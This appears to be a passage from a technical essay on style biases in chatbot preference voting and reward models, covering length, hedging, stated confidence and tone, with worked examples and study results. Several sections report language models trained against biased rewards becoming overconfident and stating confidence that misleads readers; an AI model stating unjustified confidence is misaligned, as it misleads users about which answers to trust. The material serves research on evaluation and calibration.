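*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended Arena's method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted each conversation into one of five tones, based on the chatbot's manner and not the subject. In a regression that also included length and formatting, the tone coefficients ran from −0.043 for negative to +0.029 for very positive. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004), and length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

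In the unadjusted votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A cheerful answer would have failed at that task, so a single coefficient for negativity combines requested and unwanted rudeness. The team warns of hidden confounders here too, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

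A second source of votes gives similar results for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into the company's chat application, where users occasionally compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Scale AI adjusts for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. The combined adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth.

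Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says hidden confounders could also explain the result. One possible confounder is actual thinking, since Claude models with extended thinking respond more slowly and beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second place to seventh. If the extra time improved some of its answers, the adjustment may have penalised the model for that improvement.

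OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when Scale AI accessed them through their APIs, and they tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. This adjustment seems fair if the aim is to measure what o3 knows, because a developer can fix its formatting with a short instruction. However, a user who had to read the badly formatted answer still had a worse experience.

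### Average voters and particular ones

Such users are a reason to doubt that style should always be removed from the score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert objects to dismissing this kind of training as "just style transfer". He argues that style is one of the things people value, which is why an author can write a bestseller by retelling familiar stories. He attributes the Llama 3 Instruct models' high Arena scores to their more entertaining personality, since they were more succinct and clever than their rivals, and argues that making a model more fun is a benefit in itself.

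Lambert also writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and compares two answers to the same question about RLHF, from versions of one model before and after preference training. Lambert describes their information as similar and attributes the difference to structure, formatting and length. But the second answer also introduces inverse reinforcement learning, which the first never mentions. Preference training seems to have changed the content as well as the layout, so the example supports Lambert's claim better than that description suggests.

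Lambert shows that a taste for some styles can be a legitimate part of the reward, but not that every vote for a style reflects a benefit. Lambert concedes that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and that not everyone shares the average preference for length. A voter who chose a long answer because it sounded authoritative might regret the choice after checking the answer, so whether length counts as spurious depends on whether the developer uses the voter's first judgement or the later one.

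The average may also describe few actual users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. With the Bradley-Terry model, the correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04. With Elo, a rating system from chess that updates after every vote, it averaged 0.43. The researchers conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

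The correlation of 0.04 almost certainly exaggerates how much users' tastes differ. Users asked an average of 59 different questions and there were about 20 models, so each model took part in perhaps six comparisons per user. With so few votes, even people with identical tastes would end up with quite different rankings. Bradley-Terry is especially unstable here because it gives an extreme strength to any model that happens to win all its comparisons, whereas Elo limits how far each vote can move a rating. Both figures come from the same votes, which suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal. To measure real disagreement, the team would have to compare these correlations with those of simulated users who share the average taste and cast equally few votes.

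Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that the differences are systematic. A model that used the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted the user's Elo ratings with 35 per cent less error than the average ranking did. But they tested it on only 18 users and chose its design by its results on those same users. Differences in topic could also explain part of the gain, since a programmer and a novelist may rank models differently without disagreeing about style.

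Individual tastes matter for style control even if the disagreement is much smaller than 0.04 suggests. Suppose half of all voters choose the answer with a list 60 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 40 per cent of the time. Voters overall choose it half the time, so the list coefficient is zero and the adjustment changes nothing, even though layout influenced both groups. A small average coefficient, such as Arena's 0.031 for lists, can therefore mean that few people care about lists or that many do but have opposing preferences.

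The average also depends on who votes. Of Scale AI's users, 88.6 per cent have a college degree and the median age is 31, so their preferences may be a poor guide to what a schoolchild or a retired person needs from an answer.

A leaderboard can leave some of these choices to its readers, as Arena does by publishing rankings with and without the adjustment. The adjusted ranking may matter more to someone who plans to give a model detailed formatting instructions, and the raw one to someone who will read its answers in their default style. A reward model returns a single score during training, so its developer has to decide beforehand whose preferences that score should represent.

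## Verbosity: when extra length carries information

Length is the strongest style feature in Arena's regression and the hardest to interpret, because very different changes to a response can affect its word count in the same way.

### Four ways to lengthen an answer

Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep, and a chatbot replies, "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the fridge." A writer could add 15 words to this answer in at least four ways.

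| Kind of length | Added words | Effect on substance |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "In other words, eggs that you have hard-boiled will last roughly seven days when refrigerated." | None |
| Padding | "Food storage is something that many people wonder about, and it is a good question." | Adds nothing about eggs |
| Explanation | "Boiling removes a coating that seals the shell, so bacteria can enter through the pores." | Adds a reason, which could be false |
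| New claims | "Put them in within two hours of cooking, and throw away any left out longer." | Changes what the user should do |

All four versions have 25 words, so they all receive the same length penalty. By Frege's test, the repetition adds nothing, since anyone who accepts the first sentence must accept the second. The padding asserts something, but an editor could delete it without losing any of the answer. The explanation and the new claims are substance, because a reader could accept that eggs keep for a week and still doubt the explanation about the coating or the two-hour limit.

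How much the extra substance matters depends on the user. Someone deciding whether to eat Tuesday's eggs doesn't need to know about the coating, but someone who left the eggs on the counter overnight needs to know the two-hour limit and could be misled by the short answer.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) draw a similar line when they create training data. To change an answer's length but not its content, they add or delete filler, repeat or cut sentences, paraphrase, and alter the format. They count elaboration and the removal of detail as changes of content. A classifier checks that each rewritten answer still means the same as the original.

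They use these rewrites to find pairs in which a reward model chose an answer for its length. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They change the length of each answer in several ways, and if the preference reverses in more than half of the new comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length. They then train the model to prefer B to a version of A cut to B's length. This makes sense if A rambles. But if A is longer because it explains more, nobody can cut it to B's length and keep all its content, so the method relies on the classifier to reject the shortened versions.

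### The exercise example

Bharadwaj and colleagues' length test has the same difficulty. They told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which it could do only by adding repetition or padding. In their example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words and changes in several other ways too.

| Short version | Long version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exercise | Exercise such as jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes a day | New claims about the kind and amount |
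| Strengthens muscles | "Muscular fortification through resistance training" | A new claim about the method, in heavier jargon |
| Reduces stress | Notably lowers cortisol, a hormone associated with stress | A new claim about the body |
| Improves heart health | "May" improve it | A weaker claim |

A reader who preferred the short version might have disliked the longer one's length, jargon or hedge, or doubted that exercise has to last half an hour. Jargon is another feature in the study, so the illustration mixes two of the biases it is meant to separate.

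In the test, reward models chose the longer answer much more often than people did. Retraining the models against length, jargon and vagueness together cut that rate from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, but reduced their disagreement with the human majority on length by only 3.6 percentage points. The retrained models chose long answers less often, but were not much better at distinguishing the ones people disliked.

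### Length as information

Early work treated length mainly as a distortion. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes it as a confounding factor that interferes with a reward model's learning of true human preferences. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

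quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Hu and colleagues define desirability as independent of length. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer adds beyond what the prompt determines.

In a test of the division between desirability and information mass, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions under various prompts, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. One experiment varied desirability and kept information mass roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. A second experiment varied information mass instead, and detailed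 answers beat ordinary ones while concise answers lost. The judge was therefore not simply rewarding word count.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The last column uses the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval.

| Instruction to the writer | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
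| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People cared about detail at least as much as the judge did, and penalized concise answers even more. The length correction moved the judge's win rates away from the human ones, although the same correction had brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's. Both results can be right, because different models may be long-winded for reasons unrelated to quality. Here one model wrote all the answers, and the longer ones probably differed mostly in how much information they contained, so the correction removed credit that people thought the answers deserved.

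Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. When they did this for Tülu 2 models, whose answers had become 39 to 45 per cent longer after DPO, between 68 and 84 per cent of the gain in win rate remained. Most of the improvement was therefore not due to length alone, though answers within a band can still differ by up to 200 words.

The theory's weak point is that information mass doesn't depend on truth. The invented "autumn hormone" in Shinoda's example adds information just as a real hormone would, so the formula raises the score for it and relies on desirability to lower it again. The theory also assumes by definition that desirability is independent of length, rather than showing that it is.

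Hu and colleagues report that ten reward models all scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest on average, and they call this length bias. But people ranked the same kinds of answer in the same order. Hu's own theory allows that the reward models were responding to information, so the order alone doesn't show a bias.

### Reward models that penalise long answers

In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, a long solution can be just as correct as a short one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one of about 184 words. The short correct solutions have about 171 words and the long ones about 477. The last column shows the results after the researchers projected out the verbosity direction.

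| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7 per cent reflects a bias towards long answers rather than mathematical ability. The newer models usually identified correct solutions, but less reliably when those solutions were long. AllenAI's model scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one in 44 per cent of pairs.

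The researchers lengthened the solutions by prompting for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so the extra length was not just padding. They checked the solutions before lengthening them, so mistakes in the added steps could explain some of the drop in accuracy. Such mistakes can't explain most of the drop in AllenAI's model, because removing one direction recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy and left accuracy on short solutions almost unchanged.

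On RewardBench 2, a broader set of questions, the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. Correcting for verbosity raised the correlation for AllenAI's model from 0.37 to 0.44, because the correction removed a penalty on length. A developer who saw only the original correlation might have concluded that the model favoured length and added another penalty, making its judgement of long mathematical solutions even worse.

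Overcorrection does more harm when a language model trains on the scores. In an experiment by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a small Llama model learned from the reward

score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With the length penalty set to λ = 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 50-token answer loses 2, so the longer answer needs ten more points from the reward model to match the shorter one's total. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. When λ was zero, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Perhaps the model shortened its answers by leaving out statements of uncertainty and intermediate reasoning, which a reader might have valued more than brevity.

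Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction succeeded, overcorrected or shifted the bias to another feature. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the trained language model will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend examining answers after training or best-of-n selection, and measuring confidence, sycophancy and correctness as well as length.

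### Fitting the curve and reading the prompt

A penalty with a fixed λ is appropriate only if every extra token raises the score equally. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty would keep lowering scores beyond that point, even though extra length no longer raised them, which is one way to overcorrect.

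Zhao and colleagues then retrained the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve, updating the two networks in turn. With a Qwen2.5-7B reward model, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A language model trained by DPO on the corrected model's choices wrote answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 without the correction. Its win rate against the model it started from was also higher, 67.3 per cent instead of 61.7.

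These are good results, but a network whose only input is length cannot identify why short answers score badly. Many answers under 100 tokens may score badly because they leave out something the user needed, and the correction removes that deserved penalty along with the bias. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, because people often rate thorough explanations higher and sometimes ask for them.

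The prompt can help to decide how much length should count. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", which they think calls for a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model learns a weight w from the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

An ordinary reward model was right on 62.2 per cent of comparisons from the WebGPT dataset. ODIN, which discards the length score, was right on 57.9 per cent, and the adaptive model on 63.2 per cent. On what Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive" data, ODIN's error rate was 45 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the ordinary model. But they sorted the data by which answer was longer, not by what the prompt required, so a model that always chose the longer answer would score very well on the length-sensitive part.

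Their comparison of internet forums is more informative. The correlation between human ratings and length varied across forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than ODIN's. Training with the adaptive model also produced answers about 13 per cent shorter than training with the ordinary reward model, and GPT-4o judged them better in 37 per cent of comparisons and worse in 28 per cent.

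Sometimes the user simply states the length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow such instructions. Their remedy reverses the usual comparison. An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two answers, while theirs has one answer and two prompts:

P(prompt 1 suits the answer better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(prompt 1, answer) − r(prompt 2, answer))))

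A good 120-word explanation of photosynthesis should score higher for the prompt "Explain photosynthesis" than for "Explain photosynthesis in at most 50 words". The response is the same in both cases, so the reward model cannot get the comparison right by favoring long or short answers in general. It has to learn whether the length suits the request. The training data also includes the opposite case, in which a rejected answer suits the prompt better after a length requirement that it meets is added.

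Cai and colleagues train on these comparisons together with the ordinary ones. They report that their reward models are more accurate than ODIN across several model families, and that their language models give better answers in fewer words. Full invariance to length would be a mistake, because a 120-word answer fails part of the task if the user asked for 50 words. However, most users don't state a length, so the reward model still has to infer the right one for their prompts from people's choices.

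### Which parts of length are style

Repetition and most layout are style in a fairly strict sense, since an editor can remove them without losing any claims. Experiments mostly support this. Li's correction nearly eliminated a planted preference for bold type and lists, and Hu's judge gave no credit for an answer pasted three times. Exceptions include a list that hides which event caused which, and a warning that a writer repeats because readers tend to miss it.

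Although repetition can be separated from substance, a developer can reasonably penalise needless repetition because it wastes the reader's time. A correction that only makes the score independent of repetition would not go far enough, since an answer stated three times would score the same as that answer stated once.

Explanation is harder to separate from substance. People usually preferred Hu's detailed answers, but they usually rejected the longer answer in Bharadwaj's pairs, where the rewriter was supposed to add only length. The studies used different questions and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a preference for useful information could explain both results, which a preference for length alone can't.

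Explanation was separable as style in Fein's mathematics problems because the test measured only whether the final result was correct. Removing the verbosity direction brought accuracy on long solutions close to accuracy on short ones for most of the models. But a pupil who wanted to understand the method would care about the added steps, and a reward model that gave them no weight would serve that pupil badly.

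The best length therefore depends on the reader as well as the prompt, though direct evidence about readers is thin. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a dataset of synthetic personas in which preferred and rejected answers were about equally long on average, but the persona of an AI professor strongly favoured longer ones. The paper suggests that this reflects an assumption that professors want all the information possible, so the result may reflect GPT-4's idea of a professor more than what real professors prefer. Real people do seem to differ, since human judges agreed less about length than about any of the other four features Bharadwaj studied.

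## Hedging: when a qualifier changes the claim

Whether removing a hedge changes a claim depends on why the writer hedged. Hedging still looks easier to isolate than length, because an editor can delete "probably" and leave a sentence that makes sense, while halving an answer requires choosing what to cut.

### Doubt, politeness and habit

Some hedges change the conditions under which a sentence is true, so they count as content by Frege's test. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) notes that "sort of a bird" is true of a chicken but false of a robin, which is a bird without qualification. Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but not one "strictly speaking", because he met the definition without holding the views typical of Quakers.

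Other hedges soften what a speaker is doing. Lakoff points out that a sergeant who tells a private "You might want to close that window" has not, strictly speaking, given an order. The private is still expected to close it.

According to *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005), academic writers hedge to state how far the evidence supports a claim, to protect themselves in case they are wrong, and to show respect for readers who may disagree. The amount of hedging depends on the field and the genre. Marketing articles had 20 hedges per 1,000 words, while electrical engineering articles had 8.2. Research articles had almost three times as many hedges as textbooks in the same disciplines.

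The table has an invented example of a hedge that expresses doubt, one that is polite and one that follows a genre's habits.

| Reason for the hedge | With the hedge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "The rash is probably an allergy." | "The rash is an allergy." |
| Politeness | "I think you may have forgotten the attachment." | "You forgot the attachment." |
| Habit of the genre | "The results suggest that the treated patients recovered sooner." | "The treated patients recovered sooner." |

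If the email plainly has no attachment and the researchers timed every patient's recovery, an editor could delete the second and third hedges without misleading anyone. "You may have forgotten" is literally weaker than "you forgot", but both people know the file is missing. But deleting "probably" from the first sentence turns a likely diagnosis into a definite one.

The same words can express real doubt elsewhere. "The results suggest that the treatment speeds recovery" starts like the third example, but here "suggest" marks real doubt, because the trial may not justify a conclusion about causes. Hyland warns that it is "hazardous" to assign a function to a hedge from its form, and that one hedge often has several motives. Biber counts words like "maybe" as a sign of involvement in his dimensions, but these counts cannot separate the motives either.

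How much a genre hedges can reflect how settled its claims are. Textbooks hedge less partly because they mostly present accepted knowledge, so their confident tone is often justified. But a sociologist told Hyland about wanting to sound committed even when uncertain, so a missing hedge isn't reliable evidence that a writer is confident.

### What "probably" is worth

Weather forecasters have long faced the problem of scoring a statement that is only probably true. One solution is the Brier score:

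Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that a chatbot identifies mushrooms from photographs and is right 70 per cent of the time. It can reply "It's a chanterelle", which we take to mean 100 per cent, or "It's probably a chanterelle", which we take to mean 70 per cent. The expected scores are

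"It's a chanterelle": 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

"It's probably a chanterelle": 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Both replies name the same mushroom and are right equally often, so their scores differ only because of "probably". No other stated probability would have a better expected score than 70 per cent here. A scoring rule under which honest confidence always has the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. "Probably" also gives the reader a reason to ask an expert before eating the mushroom.

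People attach different numbers to "probably", and some may hear a flat statement as 95 per cent certain. In that case the flat statement's expected score improves only to 0.27. The argument assumes only that "probably" conveys a level of confidence closer to the truth than a flat statement does.

The hedge is not always an improvement, however.

| Chance that the chatbot is right | Expected score of "X" | Expected score of "probably X" |
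|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The hedge improves the answer below 85 per cent and makes it worse above that. A reward model that gave "probably" a fixed bonus would therefore score hedged answers to easy questions too high, and one that gave it a fixed penalty would score hedged answers to hard questions too low. A reward model that ignored the word would not account for its effect in either case.

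### Why confident answers win

Human raters often fail to notice when confidence is unjustified. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some answers followed a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, and others followed one to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error.

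| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones. The crowd workers reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often.

The instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong, and many more of them were refusals, which these figures exclude. The researchers also concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. But differences in content cannot easily explain why the two groups disagreed most about the assertive answers.

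Assertive answers also received higher overall quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive. The preference labels for reward models come from people like these raters, so a model that met Bharadwaj's standard of matching human choices would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

Reward models show a similar preference for stated confidence even when the answers are otherwise identical. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when the stated confidence was high than when it was low, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answer had a low number and the bad answer had a high one, the models chose the bad answer much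 more often than before.

In this experiment, a program can change the number and leave every other word alone, which avoids the usual trouble with rewriting. Stated confidence is therefore about as easy to isolate as bold type. But a reward should take the number into account, because "Confidence: 9" on a wrong answer misinforms the reader in a way that bold type doesn't.

### How an ideal reward model would rank hedged answers

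Fein and colleagues write down how a reward model that knows the answer should treat a hedge. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty, in this case "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The ideal ranking is

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the four answers in the same order. If the hedge means 70 per cent, they score 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1.

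A reward model can rank responses correctly and still fail to teach honest hedging, because the distances between the scores also matter. The table compares two invented reward models that both produce the correct ranking. The second uses one minus the Brier score.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, hedged | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Incorrect, hedged | 0.1 | 0.51 |
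| Incorrect, direct | 0 | 0 |
| Average for a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and never hedges | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average for the same chatbot if it always hedges | 0.17 | 0.79 |

A chatbot trained on the first model's scores would learn never to express uncertainty. A test that checks only which of two answers scores higher would not reveal the flaw in those scores.

A hedge can lead a reward model to rank a correct answer below an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When the correct answer had a hedge and the incorrect one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, the oldest model, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B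 scored the hedged version higher only 0.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers then projected out the hedging direction, as they had done for verbosity, and the average drop nearly disappeared. Depending on the model, accuracy with a hedged correct answer was now between 1.8 points lower and 3.6 points higher than without the hedge.

After the projection, the models did not choose roughly at random between direct and hedged copies of an answer, which they should have done if the hedge were noise and the projection had removed every trace of it. The table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct copy of a correct answer on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

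| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the reward model had got right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Questions it had got wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, the model preferred directness whether or not it could identify the right answer. Afterwards, it usually preferred the direct copy on questions it could answer and the hedged copy on those it couldn't. The projection seems to have removed a general preference for directness while leaving a more useful response to hedging that depended on the question. However, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct copy 60.8 per cent of the time on mathematics questions it had got wrong.

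The correction also affected ordinary answers. On RewardBench 2, it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases, and another language model rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain (3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40). Overall accuracy hardly changed despite the extra uncertainty.

### When removal destroys information

A second experiment by Fein and colleagues tests more directly whether confidence wording is noise. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer. They then added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored best. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others, so the two results should correlate.

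For this experiment, the team removed the directions for the three confidence labels, which are separate from the direction for "I'm not entirely sure". They also varied the strength of the projection from half removal (α = 0.5) to full removal (α = 1) and beyond. At α = 1.5, the projection reverses the original component and leaves it at half its original size.

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
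|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models, probably because a blanket preference for "high" had been hiding the information their scores carried about the answers. In the two Llama-based models, full removal eliminated more than 60 per cent of the correlation, so the directions must have carried information about whether an answer was right. Half removal worked better for these two models, raising AllenAI's correlation and leaving Skywork-Llama's unchanged. At α = 1.5, the four newer models had little or no correlation left. DeBERTa's correlation was almost zero to begin with.

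The same edit can therefore repair one reward model and damage another, and a developer can tell which only by testing the model on questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues instead use accuracy on preference data to limit BiasReducer's edits, including the one for confidence. This is a weaker safeguard because, if the annotators trusted assertive answers too readily, an edit could make the reward model worse at matching confidence to correctness without losing much accuracy on their votes.

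### Rewards for confidence that fits

Some researchers have tried to reward well-judged confidence instead of removing its effect on the score. In the first of two methods they tested, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model on pairs of answers that were identical except for their confidence numbers. The high-confidence copy was supposed to score higher if people had preferred the answer, and the low-confidence copy if they had rejected it. Whether confidence raises the score then depends on the rest of the answer, as one would expect of a feature that is often necessary for accuracy but rarely sufficient.

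Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted score = s + 2 × (s − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here s is the answer's score without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of earlier scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets an adjusted score of 3.8 when it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 2.2 when it states 0.1. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1.

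The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answering multiple-choice commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Discrimination (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence is useless for telling them apart. All three trained versions received some prompts that asked for a confidence number.

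| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Adjusted score | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Training with the ordinary reward model made the language model more accurate but made its stated confidence almost useless. Both corrections sharply reduced the calibration error and kept the gain in accuracy, but neither made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it had been before training. A model that is right 77 per cent of the time could bring its calibration error close to zero by stating 77 per cent confidence in every answer, but that would not help the user decide which answers to check.

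Both methods also use preferences or reward scores as a substitute for correctness. If a reward model overrated a false answer because of its bold type, the adjusted score would train the language model to state that answer more confidently.

With mathematics problems, developers can use the known results instead. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes ordered from those expected to encourage overconfidence to those expected to encourage underconfidence. Small Qwen and Gemma models were generally less overconfident under schemes further along this range. The exception was a Qwen 3 model on one dataset, where many answers were in an invalid format, which lowered the measured accuracy and so distorted the calibration. A Qwen 2.5 model trained on one set of mathematics problems with a reward based on the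 Brier score was well calibrated.

These results are good evidence that a reward can teach calibrated confidence when the answer can be checked. They apply less directly to phrases such as "the evidence leans towards", because a developer would first have to decide how much confidence each phrase expresses.

### Hedges that mean nothing

Defenders of debiasing can fairly object to rewarding hedges in general, because many hedges in chatbot answers are empty. If a chatbot starts every reply with "I may be mistaken, but", the phrase protects the developer more than it informs the user, and rewarding it would soon make it much more common. That doesn't mean the score should ignore hedges, because the same phrase can be empty in one chatbot and informative in another.

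Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first puts "I may be mistaken, but" in front of every answer. The second uses it only 30 times.

| | Answers with the hedge | Wrong among them | Answers without it | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second chatbot | 30 | 15 | 70 | 5 |

Users can learn from the first chatbot's use of the phrase only that one answer in five is wrong, not which ones to check. When the second chatbot uses the phrase, its answers are wrong half the time, compared with 7 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If users learn these rates and treat them as probabilities, the average Brier score is 0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.12 for the second. Deleting every hedge would leave the first chatbot's average score unchanged but raise the second's to 0.16.

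Either chatbot could have written the reply "I may be mistaken, but the museum opens at nine," and no analysis of the wording would reveal which one did. To find out whether the hedge is empty, a developer has to collect many answers, check them, and see whether the hedged ones are wrong more often. A reward model that sees one answer at a time can't make that comparison, but it can estimate from the question and the answer how likely an error is, and score the hedge accordingly. Fein's results suggest that some reward models already contain part of the information they would need to do this.

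The method is hardest to apply where hedges are most common. A developer can look up a museum's opening hours, but if a chatbot writes that a proposed tax "would probably reduce smoking among teenagers", nobody can check the outcome before training ends, and perhaps nobody ever will. The reward model then has to assess the studies as well as the sentence to judge whether "probably" is justified.

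## Tone: warmth, flattery and agreement

People use "tone" to mean exclamation marks, compliments, kind remarks and a readiness to give in to someone. Several lists of spurious features also group flattery and agreement together as sycophancy, but removing flattery from an answer is a very different task from removing agreement.

### Four parts of tone

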